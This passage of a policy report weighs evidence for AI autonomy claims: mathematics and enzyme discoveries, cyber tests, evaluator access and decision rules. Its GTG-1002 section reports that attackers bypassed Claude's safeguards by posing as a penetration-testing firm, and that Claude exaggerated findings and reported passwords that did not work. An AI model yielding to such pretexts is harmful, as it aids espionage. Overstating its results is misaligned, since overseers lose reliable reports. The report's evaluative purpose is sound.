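Second, level A does not depend on who posed the problem. The eigenweights problem came from research by Tony Feng, one of Aletheia's project leads, and two colleagues. They already knew some of the answers, and they posed the general problem after an earlier model had solved a special case. The paper's successes also came from a wider set of research problems, and the system made no progress by itself on most of them. An A2 rating therefore describes how one result was produced and does not measure how often the system could produce another.

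Feng and colleagues show the details behind a rating in a *human-AI interaction card*, which lists the main exchanges in order. The card below is a simplified version of theirs for a paper that generalises Problem 1051, which is about when certain infinite sums are irrational. They rated the paper C2.

| Who | Contribution |
|---|---|
| People | Gave Aletheia the problem as Erdős and a co-author had stated it in 1980 |
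| Aletheia | Solved it correctly |
| People | Stated and proved a more general version, then asked for a "meaningful, interesting generalization" |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think (a related Google system) | Proposed a still more general version, with informal arguments but no proof |
| People | Generalised it further, completed a rigorous proof, and found examples showing that the results were the best possible |

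This card shows that "AI solves Erdős problem" and "mathematicians prove a new theorem" are both true, but it leaves out some of the eight stages. People chose this solution from all of Aletheia's attempts as the one worth developing. People also checked the solution and wrote the paper, as they did for all of the papers, because the researchers believe that only humans can take responsibility for a paper.

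A card is also tidier than the work it describes. Feng and colleagues write that their interactions were clean enough to fit on cards, but when they tried to repeat this one with another system, they found it "too messy to replicate exactly". They published the raw prompts and outputs for all three cards, so readers can check what each summary leaves out. Without such records, readers have only the developer's account.

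### Two proofs of the same result

Scientific American's *Two research efforts gave AI the same open problem* describes two teams that used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra on the same problem and submitted their papers about three hours apart. The problem concerns *unclonable encryption*, which uses quantum physics to stop someone from splitting an encrypted message into two copies that can both be read once the key is known. Researchers had shown this was possible, but their methods were inefficient or relied on unproven assumptions. Both papers claim to remove these limitations and credit the model with the core ideas.

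| Stage | Seyoon Ragavan | Prabhanjan Ananth and Amit Sahai |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | Heard it in a talk, having failed to solve it a couple of years earlier | Sahai heard about it at the same institute that month |
| Directing the model | Let it work for two hours at a time, checked its progress and redirected it when necessary | Used a custom system, built to help models pursue and criticise possible solutions |
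| Core ideas | The model | The model |
| Verifying | Judged the proof sound | Refined and verified the work |
| Writing up | Reorganised the model's rough draft | Took responsibility for the claims |

Ragavan gave more direction during the work, while Ananth and Sahai relied more on direction that somebody had built into software beforehand, like the expertise built into other scaffolds. The article doesn't describe Ragavan's corrections, so it isn't clear which team gave more direction in total. A redirection could be "keep going", which supplies no mathematics, or "your third step is false, so try this method", which does. His result could therefore be an A or a C on the Aletheia scale, depending on what he typed.

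The two teams directed the model in different ways and reached the same result, so neither team's particular method was essential. But both used the same model, had a well-chosen question from the same source, and included cryptographers who could recognise a sound proof, and these shared factors may have been essential. The matching results therefore don't show that a novice could have done it. It is also not known how many other people took the question to a model and failed.

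Checking for earlier work also narrowed what was new in the result. Just before posting the paper, Ananth remembered seeing the model's proposed encryption scheme somewhere. Anne Broadbent, who had helped introduce the modern framework for this kind of encryption, had published essentially the same scheme with colleagues earlier that year. The new contribution was the proof that the scheme offered stronger security. Broadbent and another specialist found the results convincing, but neither paper had been through peer review.

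### Anthropic's enzyme search

The origin of a result is harder to establish when the earlier work is unpublished. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* announced a discovery made "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The system is found mainly in viruses that infect bacteria, and nobody knows yet what it does. It includes a gene for a *reverse transcriptase*, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, and a second gene of unknown function. A row of repeated DNA sequences beside these genes looks like part of CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool.

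*Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (Goel, 2026) reports that about 950 Claude agents searched public databases for 21 hours. They examined more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, narrowed about 3,500 candidates down to 20, and wrote a report on each. One agent noticed the repeats, counted them, measured the gaps between them and searched the literature for earlier descriptions.

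Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports Anthropic's statement that its researchers gave only the initial instructions and did the laboratory experiments. According to other coverage, people gave the agents five examples of reverse transcriptases and told them to look for unknown partner genes right beside the enzyme, but didn't mention repeats.

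| Stage | Who did it, by Anthropic's account | What outsiders still need |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | People | The reasons for choosing this family of enzymes |
| Supplying knowledge | People gave examples and a hint about neighbouring genes | The exact prompts |
| Planning and executing the search | Agents | The agents' logs and the software that coordinated them |
| Correcting | Nobody, during the 21 hours | A log of every human message |
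| Selecting | Agents picked 20 candidates, and people reviewed the reports | The other 19 reports, and any earlier searches that found nothing |
| Verifying | Agents searched the literature, and people did the experiments | Independent review |

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, then said he and his colleagues had been studying the same systems for four years. His account appears in The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article. Mestre first came across the enzymes in 2022 and is a co-inventor on a 2023 patent filing covering them. He says his group identified the repeats more than a year before Anthropic's announcement, partly by analysing the same published experiment that Claude later used. He had also shared much of this work with Claude,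 including drafts of his dissertation and of a paper. The New York Times reviewed messages and other documents that seemed to support his account of how he had used Claude, and a scientist at another institute said many people in the field knew about his work.

Anthropic replied that it knew of no *published* description of the system, that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, and that its biologists could not see those transcripts. It had already acknowledged that earlier studies identified the enzyme itself. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, it claimed only that Claude appeared to be the first to recognise the repeats and the extra protein.

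Three separate questions are in dispute. One is who found the repeats first. Mestre has a strong claim, supported by dated documents that a journalist has seen, and his claim is compatible with Anthropic's statement because his work was unpublished. Another is whether his work reached the model. His documents show that he gave the information to Claude, but only Anthropic's training and access records could show whether it went any further. The last is how much direction Anthropic's own scientists gave.

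In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, which carries CNN's reporting, Mestre says he cannot show that Anthropic took his work. He now thinks it more plausible that the search involved more scientific knowledge and human direction than Anthropic suggested. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas, pointed out that four of the six authors of Anthropic's report are senior molecular biologists. The lead author used to work in the laboratory of Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for CRISPR. Experts like these could have made the search far more likely to succeed just by writing a good opening prompt.

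The best evidence comes from Anthropic's ten further runs of the search, described in *Claude prošel miliardy genetických záznamů a našel ve virech něco*, an article on the Czech technology site SMARTmania. The agents nearly always found the same group of enzymes, but they missed the repeats every time because they never looked at the DNA just before the genes. When Anthropic gave that DNA directly to its strongest models, they recognised the repeats in at least 90% of trials.

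Looking at that piece of DNA was therefore the decisive step. In the original run, a supervising agent told another agent to look there. If a person had given that instruction in one sentence, the model's share of the 210 million tokens used would still have been over 99.99%, but the description "with only high-level direction" would have been badly misleading.

The failed reruns don't show that a person intervened. If the search succeeds one time in ten, ten failures in a row happen about 35% of the time, so the original run may have been lucky. The reruns also count somewhat against the idea that Claude had learned about the repeats from Mestre's files, since a model that knew about them would probably have looked for them more often. The 90% result helps answer Mestre's doubt that agents could have found such a rare pattern so quickly. The message log from the original run would show whether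 anybody steered the agents, but not how much expertise went into the prompt, so Anthropic should publish both.

### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

An attack is harder to reconstruct than a discovery because the attackers, who know most about it, are hiding. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it calls GTG-1002, which it linked to the Chinese state, had used Claude to spy on companies and government agencies. The group tried to break into about 30 organisations and succeeded with a few. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work, and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decision points in each campaign.

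According to Anthropic, people chose the targets and built the scaffold that let Claude run ordinary hacking tools. They got around its safeguards by pretending to work for a security company that was testing its clients' defences. During the attacks, they decided when to move from scouting a network to breaking in, whether to use stolen passwords, and which data to take. They also had to check Claude's claims, because it sometimes exaggerated what it had found or reported passwords that didn't work.

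The 80% to 90% figure may well be right, but it is weak evidence of how dangerous Claude would be if less skilled people used it. People chose the problem, did much of the planning, and made the decisions that carried the most risk. Some of these decisions may have been routine approvals that a novice could give, and others may have depended on years of experience, but counting them doesn't distinguish the two.

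Security researchers criticised the report for leaving out *indicators of compromise*, the technical traces, such as network addresses, that let defenders recognise an attack and compare it with others. It also left out the prompts and logs, so outsiders could not check the percentage or tell what it was a percentage of. Counting requests, commands or hours of work would give different figures. Critics also asked how much Claude had added, given that the group relied on widely available tools that attackers already automate. Anthropic has good reasons not to publish a working guide to the attack, but it could show the logs to a government body such as AISI, which could confirm or correct the figure.

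### Developers' own autonomy figures

Developers also publish figures on AI autonomy in their everyday work. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

Such a figure is sensitive to errors in the rating. Suppose Claude really leads 20% of the tasks. If the rating model recognises 90% of those and wrongly includes 10% of the others, the reported share is

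0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.26

or 26%. These error rates are invented, but they show why a developer should have people rate a random sample of the same tasks without seeing the model's ratings. Even that would not be fully independent if the people worked for the developer.

The share of work Claude leads also depends on whether it is measured in tasks or hours. If Claude led 26 one-hour tasks and people led 74 ten-hour tasks, Claude would have led 26% of the tasks but only about 3% of the hours. Neither measure shows which stages people kept for themselves. A team that chooses the question, approves the plan and rejects bad results may be contributing most of what matters, even if the model leads everything in between.

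OpenAI's estimates, mentioned earlier, are closer to what an official needs because they concern how often agents finish a research task by themselves. But the tasks an agent didn't finish alone could include some that needed only one small hint and others it could not do at all. For an official to tell these apart, OpenAI would need to report the success rate with help and what the help was. OpenAI's estimates, like Anthropic's, also come from the developer.

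In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried a different approach, which they call a *shadow evaluation*. They took the central questions of two unpublished AI papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, extra computing power for experiments, and web access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded its work as if it were a conference submission.

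The agents did all the engineering without human help, and the authors firmly rejected both papers. The overall scores were 2 and 1 out of 6. By stage, the agents' record looks like this:

- *Planning.* They proposed research directions much like the authors' own. But they then tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets, and treated the weak negative results as real findings.
- *Executing.* They wrote the code and ran the experiments. They used less than half of their budget for model use, though they had instructions encouraging them to spend what was left.
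- *Correcting.* AI reviewers pointed out many of the problems that the human authors later raised. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both dropped their most ambitious goals within ten hours and never changed course substantially after that.
- *Verifying.* They couldn't tell when they had answered the question adequately. Their own reviews never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds, but they stopped with hours to spare.

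So an agent can do nearly all the steps of a research project and still produce a paper that nobody should publish. This suggests that the share of work a model leads is a poor guide to what would happen if the people left. It doesn't contradict Anthropic's 26%, because much of an AI company's research is engineering, and its staff can supply the judgement that these agents lacked.

The study covers only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. The scaffold might also have limited the agents' performance, although GPT-5.6 Sol, run in OpenAI's own scaffold on one of the questions, failed in nearly all the same ways. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the study with newer models, which may do better.

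### Rerunning the work from a sealed start

Records show what people did, but not whether it was necessary. The strongest check is to repeat the work from a *sealed* starting point, with all the human input fixed in advance:

1. Restore the model version, scaffold and data that the team used, and block access to anything published since.
2. Write down everything people will tell the model, including examples and hints, and allow no other messages.
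3. Decide on the number of runs, the budget for each and the scoring rule, then count every run.
4. Repeat the runs with one human contribution added or removed.

The last step is to measure how much a contribution raised the success rate. If the model succeeds in 1 of 20 runs without a certain hint and in 16 of 20 with it, the hint adds about 75 percentage points. Anthropic's enzyme tests come close to this, but the ten reruns tested the whole search, while the 90% figure came from a separate test in which the models were already given the right DNA. Running the full search with the added instruction "read the DNA before each gene" would show how much that instruction helps.

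The FirstProof mathematics contest provides an example of fixed human input. In February 2026 a group of mathematicians released ten research problems they had solved but not published, and gave AI developers about a week to solve them. Feng and colleagues pasted the problems into Aletheia unchanged and used a checking prompt they had written beforehand. They ran two versions of the system. By majority vote of the experts they consulted, one solved four problems and the other five.

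The reported score was six, because the team counted a problem as solved if either version got it right. That rule is generous, like AISI's practice of counting any correct submission. OpenAI also entered the contest, and experts seem to accept five of its solutions. OpenAI acknowledges that people gave its model some guidance but didn't disclose what it was, so the two scores are hard to compare even though the problems were the same.

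FirstProof can't be run again in the same way because its organisers published their solutions when the contest ended, so any later run risks contamination. Feng and colleagues call research problems "single use" for this reason. So a sealed rerun works best before the announcement. Afterwards, it requires the original model version, which the developer may have retired, and a copy of the data as it was at the time. Blocking web access isn't enough if the model learned the answer in training.

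Hindsight can also influence the prompt. Once a team knows that the important clue was beside the gene, an instruction to "examine the surrounding region carefully" may seem like neutral advice. A rerun should therefore use the original prompt, word for word, or one written by someone who doesn't know the answer.

Even a perfect rerun can't prove what happened the first time. If it succeeds often, the listed human input was enough, though the team may have given more. If it always fails, the original success may have been luck or depended on help that nobody wrote down. Rerunning a cyberattack also requires a simulated network, because nobody can ethically repeat the attack on the real victims.

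If the answer is already public, an official can give the model a similar problem whose answer isn't. Kirgis and colleagues did this with unpublished papers, each of which took days of expert grading. Such a test shows whether the model can do this kind of work now, with a known amount of help. It can't show who deserves credit for the original result, but whether to restrict the model rarely depends on that.

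## Deciding which evidence to demand first

Reading logs, rerunning a task on older models, building new tests and running a trial with people could together take most of a year. An official who has to decide about a model next week should start with the evidence most likely to change the decision, allowing for the time and money it takes to get and how easily an interested party could shape it.

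### What a comparison is worth

Suppose, using invented figures, that an official thinks there is a 30% chance that a new model is dangerous, meaning it would let attackers do something they can't do with existing tools. Restricting an ordinary model would lose the public $10 million worth of useful work, while clearing a dangerous one would let attackers do $40 million of damage. Out of 100 such models, 30 would be dangerous and 70 ordinary. Restricting them all would lose $700 million worth of work, and clearing them all would lead to $1.2 billion of damage, so without further evidence she should restrict the model.

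She could first ask an independent tester to give the same task to older models. If a new model is dangerous, older ones will usually fail at what it did:

| Result of the comparison | Dangerous models | Ordinary models | Better decision | Cost of mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older models fail | 27 | 14 | Restrict | 14 × $10 million = $140 million |
| Older models succeed | 3 | 56 | Clear | 3 × $40 million = $120 million |

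Mistakes now cost $260 million instead of $700 million, which saves $4.4 million per model. The comparison itself might cost a few thousand dollars.

Now suppose the developer points the older models to the faulty code when running the comparison. With this hint, they succeed in 18 of the 30 dangerous cases instead of 3. Clearing the models after a success would then cost 18 × $40 million, or $720 million, while restricting them would cost $560 million. The official should therefore restrict the model even if the older ones succeed, and certainly if they fail. The comparison is useless to her because neither result would change her decision, even if the developer reported every score truthfully.

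### A default order

For most claims, this order is a sensible starting point:

| Evidence | How it could change the decision | Cost and time | How an interested party could shape it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Complete run records, with every attempt and human input | Reveals that a success was rare, or that an expert did the hard part | Almost nothing to request, and days to read | Leaving out failed runs or early set-up work |
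| 2. The same task given to weaker models and existing tools | Reveals that restricting this model would achieve little | Often a few thousand dollars and a few days | Choosing the comparison models or giving them hints |
| 3. Independent runs on held-out tasks | Establishes a reliable ability, or a limit under stated conditions | Cheap to run, but new tasks can take months to build | Seeing the tasks early or limiting the testers' access |
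| 4. A controlled comparison with the relevant users | Measures how much the model helps people | Hundreds of thousands of dollars and several months | Choosing a task that is too easy or too hard, or recruiting too few people |

Run records come first mainly because an official can request them with one letter. Staff may also delete or tidy up records that nobody has asked for, and testers need the original prompts and budgets to set up a fair comparison. But a developer can easily leave things out of the records without outsiders noticing. If there is time for only one check, the comparison with weaker models is usually better. An official with time for both can start them on the same day, because the developer supplies the records and somebody else runs the comparison.

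Comparing the new model with weaker ones is most informative when a weaker model succeeds. If the weaker models all fail, the new model may be better, or the testers may have used poor prompts or stopped too soon. More effort with the weaker models can show which explanation is right, but eventually it makes more sense to test the new model on fresh tasks.

A controlled trial comes last because it is expensive and slow. An official can skip it if the model completes whole attacks by itself, but not if the danger may come mainly from what people can do with the model's help, as with the hypothetical Model Q.

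### A suspected cyber capability

The independent test should come first in cases like Zero Energy, AISI's newest test network. It simulates a company that does sensitive research, with much stronger defences than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. An agent starts without a password and has to gain administrative control of the research systems. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reported in December that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

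AISI needed five months to design, build and secure the network, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). An independent run on a held-out task then took less than a day and cost less than $200, which is probably quicker than getting a developer to release its logs. Public bodies that want fast answers therefore have to build tests before they need them and keep the details private afterwards.

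The results already include a comparison with weaker models, but which comparison matters depends on the decision. Sol's failures suggest that the Astra models brought something new. An official deciding whether to restrict only GPT-6.2 Astra should compare it with GPT-6 Astra, which was already on the market. Both solved the network, so attackers who lost the newer model could get the same result for about $260 more per run. (AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, which real attackers would have to get past.)

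Several cheap requests could still change the picture:

- *The unfinished runs.* "Every completed run" leaves open how many runs didn't finish, and why. If ten runs started and only five finished, the phrase could describe a 50% success rate. The Jakarta Post also gives a time of just over five hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, about a third of the median, so it probably describes one of the faster runs.
- *A repeat with the router fixed.* A configuration error let the models reach protected services directly, without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines. Ten more runs with GPT-6.2 Astra would cost about $1,700 in model use.
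- *A defended network.* The network had automated protection but no human or AI team responding to alarms. AISI had also turned off one of Windows' security features because it didn't work well in the simulation.

AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", since better scaffolds or bigger budgets could improve the results. But the router error inflates the results, so they are a less reliable minimum than that phrase suggests. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, a senior official at the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises British organisations on defence, says the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation.

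AISI didn't measure how much the models could help a human attacker. A trial with novices would be a low priority here because the models needed no help. A trial with skilled attackers against a defended network would be more useful, since the models' own success rate there is unknown.

### A claim of research autonomy

Run records are the most important evidence for claims that AI is taking over AI research, and a comparison with older models can wait. On 30 November the British government published AISI's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). According to the Russian business site Inc. Russia, the letter warned that companies' use of AI to develop the next models could speed up progress considerably in 2027.

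Besides Anthropic's figure of 26%, AISI cited two from OpenAI. The average OpenAI researcher directs agents that do the equivalent of nearly six eight-hour working days every day, up from about half a day at the start of the year. At OpenAI's public prices, the agents' work in September would have cost about twice the researchers' pay, excluding their shares in the company. AISI acknowledged that much of this evidence rests on the developers' own assessments.

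These figures measure how much work agents do, which is a poor guide to how fast research advances. Suppose a project takes people 100 hours, and agents can do 60 hours of that work instantly. People still need 40 hours for the rest, so the project goes at most 2.5 times as fast, however many days of work the agents do on their part.

The official wants to know what would happen if people stepped back, whereas testing an older model on the same project would show whether AI has improved. She should first ask for the complete records of a random sample of projects, including the abandoned ones, and an outsider should draw the sample. She should then ask for sealed runs on held-out research questions.

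A controlled comparison would also be easier than usual, since the relevant users are the developer's own staff. The company could randomly assign projects to the newest model or the previous one. People who don't know which model was used could then judge the finished work. The difference in time and quality would be better evidence of the pace of research than any count of agent hours.

This evidence concerns models that the public can't use yet. Companies use their strongest models internally for months before release, and may never release some of them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model come too late, because some of the worst risks arise during internal use and depend on the company's procedures as well as on the model. Apollo tests models and hopes to do more of this work inside companies,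 so it has an interest in the conclusion. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) similarly notes that risks now emerge during development.

### A model evidence request

The request below starts from a claim that answers the seven questions in the opening section. An official can delete any items from it that couldn't change her decision.

| Item | Question it answers | Who can produce it | How to verify it |
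|---|---|---|---|
| A log of every run, including failed, unfinished and set-up runs, with the total bill | How often does it work, and at what cost? | Whoever ran the system | Compare the number of runs and tokens with billing records |
| Every prompt, file, hint and correction, with time stamps | What did people contribute? | Whoever ran the system | Check the scaffold's version history and interview staff privately |
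| Results for older models, free tools and the new model on the same task | What does the new model add? | A government institute, university or security firm | Have another team repeat it with equal budgets and no hints |
| Results on fresh tasks chosen by an outsider | Does it work reliably? | A government institute or independent evaluator | Keep the tasks secret and read transcripts of successes and failures |
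| Success rates at several token budgets, with safeguards on and off | How far can a failure reassure us? | An evaluator with access before release | Check whether success is still rising at the highest budget |
| A trial with the relevant users, where misuse by people is the concern | How much does it help them? | A university or contractor | Publish the plan first and have an outside statistician analyse the data |
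| A statement of what evaluators could not see or publish | What remains unchecked? | The evaluators | Have the evaluators issue it themselves |

A sensible timetable might allow two days for the logs, a week for the comparison and two or three weeks for fresh tasks that already exist. A trial will usually have to continue after the decision.

An official will often receive the developer's own report before any of this. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for such reports after consulting 23 experts from governments, AI companies, universities and civil society. Its 28 criteria cover the test's relevance to a particular threat, its construction and scoring, the elicitation, the model's performance, the baseline, and the interpretation of the results. A reader gives one point for each criterion the report satisfies and half a point for each it partly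 satisfies.

The most useful criterion for a regulator is that the developer state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous ability, and whether it chose them before running the test. Otherwise, the developer can dismiss a worrying score after seeing it. In one invented example, a developer tests a model with multiple-choice questions about laboratory problems. It registers in advance that a score below 60%, the level of novices with a science background, would be strong evidence that the model lacks an expert's ability to solve such problems. A higher score would be only weak evidence that the model has this ability, and would lead to more testing.

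As a basis for evidence requests, STREAM has large gaps, most of which McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge. It covers how well a developer reports a test, but not how good the test was, so a laboratory that set its token limit far too low could still get full marks by disclosing the limit. The first version is for chemical and biological benchmarks. McCaslin and colleagues say it isn't sufficient for uplift studies or *red-teaming*, in which experts try to provoke dangerous behaviour, though they think many of the criteria would also suit cyber tests.

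STREAM's summary checklist has no item for complete logs, human help during runs, or questions that the model may have seen in training. It also doesn't require a report that includes a human baseline to compare the model with older ones. If a report scores high on STREAM, an official can see how the developer ran the test, but she may still need most of the items in the table.

### Who can get this evidence now

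The EU's AI Office can demand the records and test the model itself. Elsewhere, access mostly depends on developers' consent and on the White House.

AISI lost access to some models in September 2026, though it had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving AISI the early access that American testers had. Later that month, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models until American agencies had reviewed them (ITPro, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that access returned after 17 days.

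In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said AISI was testing "the latest generation of models", including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he didn't name the others. He told reporters that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", The Indian Express reported. The government then promised AISI another £120 million (The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*). AISI can use the money to improve its tests, but it still can't require an American company to submit a model.

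CAISI has the opposite problem, since it gets access but has little influence. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported in July that CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's models days before they went offline, but its findings apparently had little effect on the decision. In June, the administration stopped it from publishing its model assessments. The developers' reports on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none from CAISI. In October, the administration was planning to move three of CAISI's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. The move might give their findings more weight, but it would also add to worries about political influence.

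*Embedded evaluators*, outside testers who work within a company, could get much deeper evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September to admit them. The following month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started work. The six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but can't veto the findings, and METR may publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

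Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. So an official who hears that a model was "independently evaluated" should ask what the evaluators could see and whether they could publish without permission.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups, including METR and Apollo. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Mowshowitz hopes this first phase will lead to the full commitment.

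Anthropic compares its arrangement with independent evaluators to the way bank regulators place examiners inside large banks, but admits that the parallel isn't perfect (Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*). One important difference is that bank examiners answer to a public authority, whereas AI companies choose their own evaluators and can stop inviting them. Even a scrupulous evaluator may hesitate to publish something that would end its access. A public body could reduce this pressure by choosing the evaluators itself, or by requiring companies to choose from a list it maintains.

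Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims made by the developer. This would suit regulators, because they can act more easily on a report about a specific claim than on a general impression of the company. The official should add claims of her own so that the developer doesn't decide alone what gets checked.

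The US state of Illinois will require audits from 2028. Their value for judging capabilities will depend largely on whether auditors can run new tests or only check that a company followed its own procedures, which may be weak.

### Secrecy, security and delay

Embedded evaluators pose a greater risk of leaking trade secrets because they see more and may also work for rivals. Some of what they see, such as details about training, can be both commercially valuable and relevant to the system's risks. To limit the risk of leaks, Anthropic binds the METR team with confidentiality agreements and keeps its work separate from that of other METR staff, even those who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. Officials can also ask for less information. To check how often a system succeeded, they need the logs and the bill but not the model's architecture.

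Publishing the evidence can create a security risk, because a complete log of a successful attack shows others how to carry it out. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers leave such details out of public reports and give them to an independent body, such as AISI, which then confirms in the report that it has seen them. This confirmation adds very little unless the body also says what it checked.

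A developer can lose sales and its lead over competitors if its release is delayed. McCaslin and colleagues note that companies already produce their reports on aggressive commercial schedules, which makes errors more likely. It would help to test during development and repeat a shorter version of the tests on the final model. Officials can also avoid asking for everything at once. If an older model can already do the same job, officials need a very good reason to request an eight-week trial.

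### Deciding before the evidence is complete

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by more than 100 experts, describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act on early evidence may impose useless or unnecessary measures, but those that wait for proof may act too late. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a post on the OECD's AI website, attributes the dilemma to the difficulty of assessing the risks of such a fast-changing technology. For example, AISI's letter said AI might outpace people's ability to control it, but that its authors "remain highly uncertain", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

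A company's own standard of proof can help regulators decide which evidence to demand first. In August 2026 OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its then-unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level of cyber capability in its safety framework. Reuters reported that OpenAI paused any internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter controls. OpenAI acted without waiting for proof that the model was dangerous, which is a good standard for precautions that impose little burden and are easy to reverse.

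"Cannot rule out" is a poor standard for keeping a model off the market, because no test can prove that an ability is absent. Taken literally, it would justify a permanent ban on any capable model. Regulators can fix this by stating beforehand what would count as ruling the ability out, such as no successes in 59 well-elicited runs. That result would show, with 95% confidence, that the success rate under those conditions is below 5%.

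How much doubt should justify a restriction depends on what each mistake would cost. If *p* is the probability that the model is dangerous, *R* the cost of wrongly restricting it and *C* the cost of wrongly clearing it, restricting is the better choice when

*p* > *R* / (*R* + *C*)

With the invented costs of $10 million and $40 million, the threshold is 20%. Nobody will know these costs precisely, but even rough figures make it clear whether two officials disagree about how dangerous the model is or about how much harm a restriction does.

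Both kinds of mistake can affect security. Trusted partners were using Mythos 5 to repair important software when the model went offline in June, so if the restriction was a mistake, some flaws stayed open longer than necessary. On the other hand, governments and companies around the world took websites offline on 22 October after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language.

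The length of a restriction also matters. A two-week restriction might cost $5 million instead of $10 million. If the developer runs the model on its own computers and can withdraw it later, wrongly allowing access for two weeks might also do only half the damage, so the threshold stays at 20%. If the developer publishes the weights, it can't take them back. Wrongly clearing the model would still cost $40 million, so the threshold for a two-week pause falls to 5 / 45, or about 11%. Officials should therefore be more willing to delay an irreversible release.

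A temporary measure also needs a test for ending it. Anthropic announced on 30 November that it would delay the next stage of developing its latest model by six weeks to strengthen safety, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. A fixed period gives engineers time to work, but when it ends someone still has to decide whether the work succeeded. For a suspected hacking ability, an official could write the terms like this:

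- For 30 days, only approved security teams may use the model's full hacking abilities. Other customers keep the rest of the product.
- An independent body gives 30 fresh tasks to the new model and to the best model already on sale, with equal budgets and effort.
- The restriction ends if the new model's lead is smaller than six tasks. If the lead is six or more, the official reviews the restriction and sets a new date.

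If both models can solve half of such tasks, the new one will still lead by six or more tasks about 8% of the time by chance. If the new model can solve 80% and the older one 50%, the test detects the difference about 84% of the time. An official can use more tasks if a 16% chance of missing such a difference is too high. She should consider what to do about both models, not just the new one, if they turn out to be equally good at something dangerous.

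The terms should also cover missed deadlines. The developer gains by withholding access if the restriction ends automatically after 30 days, but the regulator has little reason to hurry if it continues until the test is finished. One solution is to pause the 30-day count while the developer withholds something the testers need, and to let the restriction lapse if the testers are late for any other reason.
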